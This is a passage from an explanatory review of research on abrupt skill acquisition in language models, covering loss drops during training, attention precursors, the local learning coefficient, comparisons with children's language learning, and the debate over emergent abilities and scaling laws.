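A similar sequence occurs when some models learn grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns by predicting a hidden 15% of the tokens in a text from the words on both sides. To predict "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, it helps to attend to "builds" and "ugly", which are grammatically connected to the hidden word. The researchers measured how accurately the model's attention picked out such connections.

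In all three seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Attention to grammatically connected words rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The model improved quickly only after that on BLiMP, a test that requires it to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. The researchers then trained more models with an extra term in the loss that penalised or rewarded this attention. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

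| Attention to grammatical connections | Loss | BLiMP score (chance is 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The results support a weaker claim, since models that could hardly use it still scored well above chance. The penalty also lowered their scores on a set of general language tasks from 0.74 to 0.69, so it may have damaged more than grammar. Rewarding the attention did not raise the BLiMP score, and ordinary runs with more of it did no better on the language tests. An observer could use the spike to predict when grammar will improve, but its size is a poor guide to how good the grammar will eventually be.

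What a model learns first can also prevent a later jump. When the researchers penalised grammatical attention, the loss dropped sharply at about 6,000 steps, apparently because the model had found another strategy. Grammatical attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual if they lifted the penalty well before that point, but it never spiked if they lifted the penalty much later. The small benefit of a brief penalty was no longer significant after longer training.

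The study located each jump at the point where a curve accelerated most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so this method cannot establish that a change is abrupt. Better evidence of abruptness is that the jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures instead of right-or-wrong scores, and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

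Other grammatical knowledge develops over a longer period. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examined how models learn the correct forms of words, using Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. Performance was flat at first, began to rise before 100 million tokens, and levelled off somewhere between 1 and 10 billion. The rise looks gradual on a logarithmic axis because the amount of text grew at least tenfold during it. But Pythia models read nearly 300 billion tokens in all, so on a linear axis the whole rise falls within the first 4% of training.

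### The same skill at different times, or never

A forecaster would want to know whether a skill that appears abruptly in one training run will appear at the same point in the next. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using ten training runs with different random seeds for each size.

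They used four tasks, each based on a single text that the model had to continue correctly:

- repeat a string of tokens to the end, after seeing it once in full
- complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, where "atten" should lead to "tion"
- give the next number in a numbered list
- work out who receives something in a sentence about Mary and John, when John is the giver

A model counted as having acquired the skill once the correct token was its most probable answer. On the string task, all the models with 160 and 410 million weights succeeded by the end of training, while some smaller ones never did. Among models of the same size that succeeded, the training step at which they first did so varied widely. Larger models acquired the skill earlier on average, so a comparison at the end of training would favour them. Even at about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights),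 most seeds often lacked the Mary-and-John skill.

The probability of the correct token typically stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, so the abruptness is not merely a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. But after the earliest part of training, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is nearly as long as the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A skill could grow steadily for several hundred steps between two copies and still look instantaneous, as infants' motor skills did in monthly records.

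To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first copy that had the skill with the copy just before it. They ran the later copy on the task text and recorded how each head distributed its attention over the tokens. Then they ran the earlier copy on the same text, replacing only one head's attention with the recorded version. They repeated this for every head and identified the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the attention of all 16 at once recovered most of the difference between the two copies.

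So the earlier copy could already do nearly everything else the answer required. In the string task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the pair in the Mrs Plum example. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly. No single head accounted for the improvement, and replacing more heads increased it.

This is strong evidence about what was missing, but the method can't predict the jump, because the replacement attention comes from a copy that already has the skill. The experiment also covers only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion weights.

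### Why the right few tokens are hard to find

Nobody can specify exactly where a model should attend in ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task where this is known. The model sees 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three input bits, whose positions never change during training. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the output bit is 0.

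A model that attends to only two of the three relevant bits can't do better than guess, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and decides the answer. The loss on that output bit can fall only when the model finds all three. In a one-layer transformer, the total loss therefore fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and each drop came from a single output bit. During one drop, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads together shifted from nearly even attention to the correct three positions.

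The difficulty roughly followed the number of sets of positions that could have been the right one.

| Input bits | Relevant bits per output | Possible sets | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | Learned |
| 32 | 16 | About 601 million | Not learned |

Training doesn't try the sets one at a time, so these numbers don't measure how long learning takes. But when the researchers nudged every head towards the correct positions, even the version with 8 relevant bits out of 16 took fewer than 1,000 steps, and its loss fell smoothly. The calculation was easy once the model attended to the right bits. More heads also helped, which the researchers attribute to each head searching separately. In a second task, each output depended only on a few neighbouring cells, but the plateau still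 got longer as the text got longer. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model whose attention was nudged in the same way left the plateau after about 100.

The explanation may not fully apply to induction heads, because these tasks have fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in each text.

Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined a plateau more closely in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* They gave a small transformer 16 numbers and trained it to copy the first, then add each later number to its predecessor, wrapping round at 17. Every training step used new examples, so the model had nothing to memorise. It soon learned to copy the first number, but then got stuck, repeating the same answer for the rest.

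During the plateau, they tracked the share of the model's attention that went to the correct numbers:

attention on the relevant positions / attention on all positions

This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. It was already growing between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. Here too, half of the right information is nearly useless, because knowing one of two numbers hardly helps to predict their sum when it wraps round.

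The share of attention on the correct positions affected how soon the model learned. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied that attention by 10 from the start, the model learned sooner, and when they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, it took much longer. Starting a new model with the attention weights of a fully trained one removed the plateau, but starting it with the trained weights of the layers that process the attended information did not. Gopalani and Hu don't explain why attention is slow to learn.

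Anyone who knows the correct positions could use this share as a precursor. The repetition is easier to observe, and it declines before the loss drops. Gopalani and Hu found related signs in real language models. At step 150 of training OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the similarity between its representations of successive output tokens was 0.93, where 1 means that the representations point in the same direction. By step 600 it had fallen to 0.43. Because this sign fades so early, it is unlikely to help predict skills that appear much later.

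### Detecting stages without knowing what to look for

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general indicator in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. We can think of the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights. The ground rises steeply in some directions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and is almost flat in others. The more ways there are to change the weights at a given point without changing the loss, the more degenerate the landscape is there.

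Their measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. If the loss may exceed its minimum by at most ε, the region's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For loss *w*⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. A low λ therefore means high degeneracy, and the researchers also interpret it as a sign of a simpler model. In a real network, they estimate λ by making small random changes to the weights and measuring the average increase in loss.

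The theory behind the measure comes from Bayesian statistics. Given *n* examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 100. As the amount of data grows smoothly, the preferred solution switches suddenly from the simple one to the complicated one at about 104,000 examples. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy. They also draw on the work of René Thom, who founded catastrophe theory, the source of the cusp model.

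The researchers tracked λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and placed a boundary wherever the curve of λ briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model between those boundaries.

| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word position |
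| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to exchange information, but neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit yet. So an abrupt skill had a preparatory period here too, although the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished circuit.

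Measuring λ requires no such knowledge, whereas the precursors in grokking depended on knowing the five frequencies and the attention share depends on knowing the correct positions. λ can also reveal changes that don't show up in average performance. A second model learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. While its λ fell, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

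A change in λ indicates that something is happening but not what, and in the last stage the researchers found nothing to explain it. They also drew the boundaries between stages using the smoothed curve of a completed run, so they did not show that λ gives advance warning. They expect only large changes to show up in λ, and they have not established that changes in degeneracy cause changes in behaviour. Training runs with other random seeds had similar stages, but the researchers do not claim that other kinds of model would.

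### Comparisons with children's language

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes three phases of training that resemble a child's development: random "babbling", then grammar, then meaning. Some of the review's evidence has little to do with how models learn. In one study it cites, researchers asked trained models to write like children of different ages, and the language became more complex as the requested age increased. This tests what a model knows about children's speech.

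The review also cites Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), who report in *Triple Phase Transitions* that the internal activity of models with about 7 billion weights became more similar to human brain activity during training, then less similar, then slightly more similar again. The brain recordings came from six adults watching films and television dramas, so they can't show whether the models developed as children do.

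Comparing the order in which skills arrive is more informative. Evanson and colleagues found that nearly all their GPT-2 models learned three grammatical skills in the same order as children, although the children were speaking Hebrew and the models only had to choose the right verb form in English. The order in which the models learned 64 tests was also similar from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.74. Some of the models' errors looked developmental. Early in training they favoured plural verbs, so their accuracy on plurals rose sharply and later fell, while their accuracy on singulars fell before it rose.

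The order depends on the training text as well as the learner. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found that models trained on speech to children learned the meanings of verbs well before grammar, while models trained on written text learned the two more closely together. The order for speech to children differs from the one in Kendiukhov's summary, where grammar comes before meaning. A model and a child may therefore follow the same order simply because some things are more common in what they hear or read.

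*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested this possibility on individual words. A word's frequency, concreteness and class already predict fairly well when children learn it. Adding the order in which models learned the words did not improve the prediction. In a separate analysis of 20 children, a model trained on a child's own language environment was slightly better than chance at telling which words the child could say, but word frequency alone did better.

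The pace of learning differs too. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) analysed repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to

(age)^κ

If κ is 1, an hour of speech contributes equally at every age, but the estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Between 20 and 22 months, the odds would rise by 10% with a κ of 1, but become about 2.7 times as high with a κ of 10.6. McMurray's simulation had shown that vocabulary can accelerate even if evidence about each word accumulates at a constant pace. Frank finds that a constant pace cannot explain how real children learn, because they would lack many early words until adolescence.

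Language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had κ values close to 1. This is good evidence that children and the models learn differently, although parents' reports also reflect how readily a child talks, and the analysis can't identify the cause of the acceleration. The acceleration also doesn't imply a jump, since children's learning speeds up smoothly in this account. The models learned individual words gradually.

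### How general the new skill is

An induction head can repeat sequences that appeared nowhere in the training text, so it has clearly learned something more general than a list of phrases. Olsson and colleagues also found heads in a model with 13 billion weights that passed the random-token test and did more than copy. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another head processed a list in which each line was labelled by type, with 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, and so on for four types. It directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, although only about a quarter of the lines were of that type. The researchers chose these heads as striking examples, so the results don't show how common such abilities are.

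A jump on one example can also mislead readers about how much a model has learned. Baherwani and colleagues based their main results on one text per task because different texts of the same kind became solvable at different training steps, even within a single model. In seven of the largest models, they compared the 16 most important heads for different copying texts. On average, about 23% of the heads that mattered for either of two texts mattered for both, compared with 5% if the heads had been chosen at random. The models therefore reused some heads across texts, but did not learn copying all at once. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model learns how to copy at one point in training and when to copy at several others.

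Children are similarly uneven. They can accept that a squashed ball of clay contains the same amount of clay but not that it weighs the same. In both children and models, when a skill appears depends on which example the researcher chose.

A newly acquired skill may not last. Kendiukhov describes experiments on artificial data in which transformers first solved a task by using examples in their input, then, with more training, stored the solution in their weights and lost the earlier ability. The overall loss kept falling during the change, so someone watching only the loss would not have noticed that the models had stopped learning from their input.

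## Abilities that appear only in larger models

A language model's skill can jump during training. Researchers have also reported jumps when they compare finished models of different sizes, each trained separately. In these comparisons, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it.

### The abilities that Wei and colleagues collected

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measured size mainly by the number of calculations used in training, which rose with the number of weights in most model families. They collected dozens of examples from published results. In most of these, researchers gave a trained model an input containing a few solved problems, followed by a new one to solve.

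| Test | Smallest model above chance | Weights | Calculations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

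The size at which an ability appeared varied among these models, which date from 2020 to 2022. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion weights and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to let abilities appear in smaller models.

Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead, as results on the Word in Context test show. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the cause might be the model's design or its training objective. PaLM later passed the test without the design change they had proposed. The PaLM models on either side of the jump in scores had 62 billion and 540 billion weights, with none in between, so the results can't show whether the ability appeared abruptly or improved steadily over that ninefold increase.

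Wei and colleagues described these abilities as unpredictable because extrapolating from small models' scores would not have revealed them. They also noticed that on six of the tests, the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer was already rising with size, even though their scores stayed near chance.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that observation into a general objection. A model might get steadily better at predicting each token, while the researcher gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If the chance of getting each token right is *p*, the answer has *L* tokens, and errors are independent, then

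chance of a completely correct answer ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures give very different pictures of the same models.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 percentage points to the whole-answer score, while the smaller increase from 0.8 to 0.99 adds 80. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and seem to have no ability. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general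 shape of the published curves.

They checked the explanation by testing GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scores for completely correct answers jumped with model size, but when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the models improved smoothly. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model gave completely correct answers more often than chance. However, only four sizes were available, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next. The results can show that small models were making progress, but four sizes so far apart are too few to tell reliably whether the improvement was smooth or sudden.

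Multiple-choice scoring uses a threshold instead of a product. A model gets full credit when it gives the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise, even if that option is a close second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score *Z* rises smoothly with model size and the test measures only how often *Z* exceeds a cutoff.

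Such a threshold produces a jump in the average only if the questions are similarly difficult. Suppose that *Z* varies between questions along a bell curve, that the cutoff is 0, and that the mean of *Z* rises from −0.5 to 0.5 as models grow. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the share of questions the model gets right rises from under 1% to over 99%. If it is 1, the share rises only from 31% to 69%. So the threshold alone doesn't fully explain a reported jump on a varied multiple-choice test.

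Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, exact match with the target text and multiple choice, which scores whether the model picks the correct option. BIG-Bench often scores the same test in several ways, so the high percentage is not simply due to a lack of other rules. Jumps in the LaMDA models' performance under multiple-choice scoring disappeared when the researchers rescored the same tests with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

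They even created jumps deliberately. They trained networks of different sizes to reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They also point out that searching through many tests, scoring rules and model families will turn up some jumps by chance.

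"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concluded that some claimed emergent abilities seem to result from how researchers analyzed the models' performance, but that language models might still have genuine ones.

### Replies to the objection

Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, and measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level, and then improved. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and this number should have fallen gradually if the model had slowly become more confident in the right option.

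This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every jump, but it does not show that abilities jump as models get larger. The researchers plotted their results against loss on ordinary text, using copies of the models saved during training. A model can reach a given loss by being larger or by training for longer, so the results are better evidence for a threshold in how well a model predicts text than for one in its number of weights.

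Some tasks do require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. It presents this as a very strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. Induction heads are a familiar example, since they normally require two layers. These cases prove that a genuine threshold is possible, but they do not show that one caused the jumps on MMLU or Word in Context. The models compared there already had dozens of layers.

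Another reply is that users may need the whole answer to be correct. Someone who asks a model for a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is real depends partly on what counts as mastering the task, as well as on the mathematical form of the score. For the person who needs the account number, the rise from 0.11 to 0.90 in the table is real, even though it results from steady progress on single digits. It need not be a surprise, though, because anyone who had measured single-digit accuracy could have calculated it.

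Wei and colleagues had raised a further difficulty before Schaeffer's paper appeared. If a problem takes several steps and only the final answer earns credit, steady improvement in the steps can explain a late jump in the score, but not why the quality of the steps themselves should suddenly rise above chance.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Both sides in this argument usually had only one trained model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, identical except for the random seed. Each network learned one of two tasks, and the researchers then tested it on longer problems than any in its training.

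| | Counting | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| What the network does | Given 5 and 9, write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Add two numbers, writing the last digit first |
| Longest problems in training | 30 | 35 |
| Length of the test problems | 60 | 40 |
| Seeds at each size | 250 | 200 |

Researchers varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately. At many sizes, some networks scored high on the long addition problems, others scored low, and few scored in between. The networks had the same design and the same kind of training data, so size alone could not explain which of them succeeded.

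To see what a typical study would have reported, the researchers drew a curve for each seed number across the sizes. They rated each curve by its "breakthroughness", a measure from the BIG-Bench project that divides the total gain by the size of a typical step:

total gain / √(median of the squared steps)

Dividing the total gain by the median step gives 83 for scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 85 (83 divided by 1) and 4 for scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 (80 divided by 20). On the counting task, one seed produced a steep jump and another a nearly straight line. Using the same seed number doesn't link networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws. A jump appears when one network's score falls in the low group and the next network's score falls in the high group.

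### A gradual chance and a sudden typical result

Zhao and colleagues argue that a run's chance of success changes gradually with model size. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over four sizes.

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
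| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The most common score jumps from 5% to 90% when the chance of success passes one half, although nothing special happens at that point. A researcher who trained one network at each size would see a single jump about 54% of the time, and it could occur at any of three places. About 39% of the time, performance would fall at least once as the networks got larger.

The real addition networks behaved much like this. As the researchers added heads or layers, the most common accuracy rose sharply at one size, while the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, which was the first to produce more than a few successful runs.

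Because of this exception, the researchers distinguished two thresholds. At the smallest sizes, every run failed. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, the scores split into a low group and a high group without first spreading through the range between them. The researchers take this as the minimum capacity, the smallest size at which a network can learn the general method. The second threshold, where most runs succeeded, came at a larger size. Someone with only one run per size would probably see the second threshold and mistake it for the minimum.

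On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width tested were almost perfect at the sequence lengths they had trained on but never generalised to longer ones. This is consistent with the task requiring a minimum number of layers. Above that minimum, single training runs overstate the limits on what a network can learn. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) likewise found that with extra training on a task, the jump in performance appears in weaker models, so some models that fail a test may have the capacity to pass it.

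On the counting task, average accuracy also fell and then rose again as the researchers widened four-layer networks. The average among successful runs rose throughout, and the fall came entirely from a lower chance of success. The researchers could not have discovered this with only one run per size.

### Two peaks without a threshold in the score

All-or-nothing scoring could have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. They took the highest token loss in each problem and averaged it across problems. They didn't average over all tokens because a network that fails on long numbers may still get most of the digits right, which would hide the few wrong ones. A single bad digit can strongly affect this measure, but the measure has no cutoff. The runs still fell into two groups on the addition task. On the counting task, the failed runs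 were more spread out.

The researchers could not afford to train hundreds of large models from scratch. For a test closer to real use, they took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and erased part of what the models had learned by replacing the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained each model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights per condition.

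| Weights in the model | Share of MMLU questions in training | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0% for most of the 80 |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | Around 25% or more for all 80 |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | Around 25% or more for all 80 |

The two groups in the second row remained when the researchers measured loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). In some conditions, this continuous measure showed groups that accuracy did not. Loss on the training text had only one peak across the 80 models, so the runs did not split into generally good and bad ones.

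MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and a model near 0% has failed to answer in the required form. The two groups therefore differ mostly in whether the model learned to produce an A, B, C or D, although models well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. Wei and colleagues reported a different jump on MMLU, from guessing to doing better than guessing. The Qwen experiment shows that a large model's test score can depend on luck in an all-or-nothing way, but it is weak evidence that models acquire knowledge of history or law that way. The 80 copies also shared nearly all their starting weights, so they are less independent than 80 models trained from scratch.

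### Finished models and growing children

Children's scores on Piaget's liquid task and the balance scale also had two peaks, and some of the children may not have learned the concept yet. The networks that failed might also have learned the skill later, since Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size can acquire a skill at very different points in training. If so, a test at the end of training separates models whose scores had already jumped from those whose scores had not, much as a test at age six does with children.

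Psychologists can return to a child who fails and watch the change happen. Nearly all children eventually learn that pouring a liquid leaves its amount the same, so the two peaks in their scores are temporary. Zhao and colleagues' training procedure made smaller and smaller updates to the network towards the end, so a network that had failed by then was unlikely to change, though some might have succeeded in a longer run. When a company releases a model, the result of the training run is permanent unless somebody trains the model further.

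Zhao and colleagues' experiment on grammar is closer to the children's case, because the low-scoring group follows a rule of its own. The task was to turn statements into questions. An English speaker turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary in the sentence, gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules, but the test used only sentences for which the rules give different questions. A network scores 100% if it always follows the English rule and 0% if it always follows the simpler one.

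With three layers, the 80 networks clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. With six layers, most scored 100% but some scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but a few were consistently wrong, like a child who always judges the amount of liquid by its height.

The change from one peak to two also resembles the cusp model, in which one valley becomes two as the variable *a* rises. The number of layers would take the place of *a*. But the only evidence comes from two sizes of network, one with a single peak at 70% and the other with two peaks at the extremes. Hysteresis would be a better test, but it has no obvious equivalent here because each network's number of layers stays fixed.

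### Many small jumps and a smooth total

The overall loss of language models falls smoothly with size, usually following a power law, which means that multiplying the size by a fixed number always reduces the avoidable loss by the same proportion. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how this smooth decline can consist entirely of jumps in individual abilities.

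They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a skill or not. It learns the most useful skills first. Each token requires one skill, and the share of tokens that require skill number *k* is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly usefulness declines down the list, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If α is 1, the first skill is needed for 61% of tokens, the second for 15% and the third for 7%.

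Let the loss on a token be *b* if the model lacks the skill and a smaller number *a* if it has it. After the model has learned the first *n* skills, its average loss is

L_n = a × (share of tokens needing skills 1 to n) + b × (share needing later skills)

Since the two shares add up to 1, this equals *a* plus (b − a) times the share that needs later skills. That share is the sum of all the p_k beyond *n*. Replacing the sum with the area under the curve x^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity, which is n^−α / α, gives

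L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

So the avoidable loss is proportional to n^−α, which is a power law. With α = 1, about 5.8% of the original avoidable loss remains after the model has learned 10 skills, and 0.6% after 100. The model learns the hundredth skill all at once, but this removes only 0.006% of the original avoidable loss, too little to notice in the total.

Michaud and colleagues relate skills to model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights can then learn ten times as many skills, and the loss falls with the same exponent α. For data, they assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. Because later skills are rarer, ten times as much data brings less than ten times as many skills, and the exponent is α/(α+1). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on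 this to derive a formula for the number of skills a model can learn, given both its size and the amount of data.

The total is smooth for the same reason that a group average is smooth when each learner jumps at a different time. The model adds an order in which skills are learned, set by usefulness, and a specific shape for the total. It also suggests why scores jump on some tests and not on others. Scores will rise sharply at one network size if a test depends on one skill, or on several that are close together in the order, and steadily if the skills it needs are scattered through the order.

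### Does real language learning come in steps?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data designed to satisfy its assumptions. The data contained 500 parity problems, each with three relevant bits, and some problems appeared far more often than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common problems. The average loss across all 500 followed the predicted power law closely as the amount of data grew, and more roughly as the networks grew. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that language has the structure the mechanism requires.

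They then measured the loss of Pythia models of seven sizes on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The loss dropped sharply at one size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes, which the researchers interpret as a sign that those tokens depend on several skills. This makes the theory hard to refute, since even a smooth curve could come from many tiny skills. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat the learning as smooth. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could have been due to chance, and Zhao and colleagues' results give good reason to suspect that.

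To find the skills, researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each one would change the weights of the smallest model. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups often don't correspond to recognisable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent although some build on others, as long multiplication builds on addition.

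Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, examined the same question with more than 110 training runs. To compare sizes, they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion weights on 10 billion tokens each. For each test token, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss as model size increased, and recorded the size at the centre of the drop. For many tokens the loss dropped among the smallest models, and for a few it dropped only among the largest. They then replaced every token's curve with the same average curve, centred at the size recorded for that token. The sum of these curves closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell, so the shape of the total depends mainly on the model sizes at which tokens are learned and hardly at all on the shapes of their individual curves.

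The same analysis worked for training steps and the amount of data. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave more weight to texts whose tokens the model was about to learn, and the loss on test text fell 11% faster. This suggests the timings measure something real about learning.

It is weaker evidence that each token is learned suddenly. An S-curve with adjustable steepness can also fit gradual improvement, and the calculation would work with any shared curve shape that is narrow compared with the spread of the curves' centres. Predicting one particular word in one text is also a much smaller achievement than the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

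Zhao's results don't exactly fit Michaud's model. In the model, size determines which skills a network has, but Zhao and colleagues found that networks of the same size can differ completely. The model can account for this if each skill has a chance of being learned that rises with size. The average loss would still fall smoothly, but a skill would no longer appear at a definite size.

### The dispute in 2026

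*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens within models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal activity. Some of these changes occurred during single training runs, so they show that a model can learn abruptly but do not by themselves show that ability jumps with model size.

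The share of claimed abilities that survive better scoring is still uncertain. Schaeffer's paper reports only that 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. Zhao and colleagues cite it as showing that 8% of the steepest cases remain emergent, but the remaining 8% of claimed cases appeared under different rules, which can also exaggerate improvement. One rule that showed possible jumps, ROUGE-L-Sum, compares an answer's wording with reference answers. In simulations, its score fell sharply when the error rate rose only slightly.

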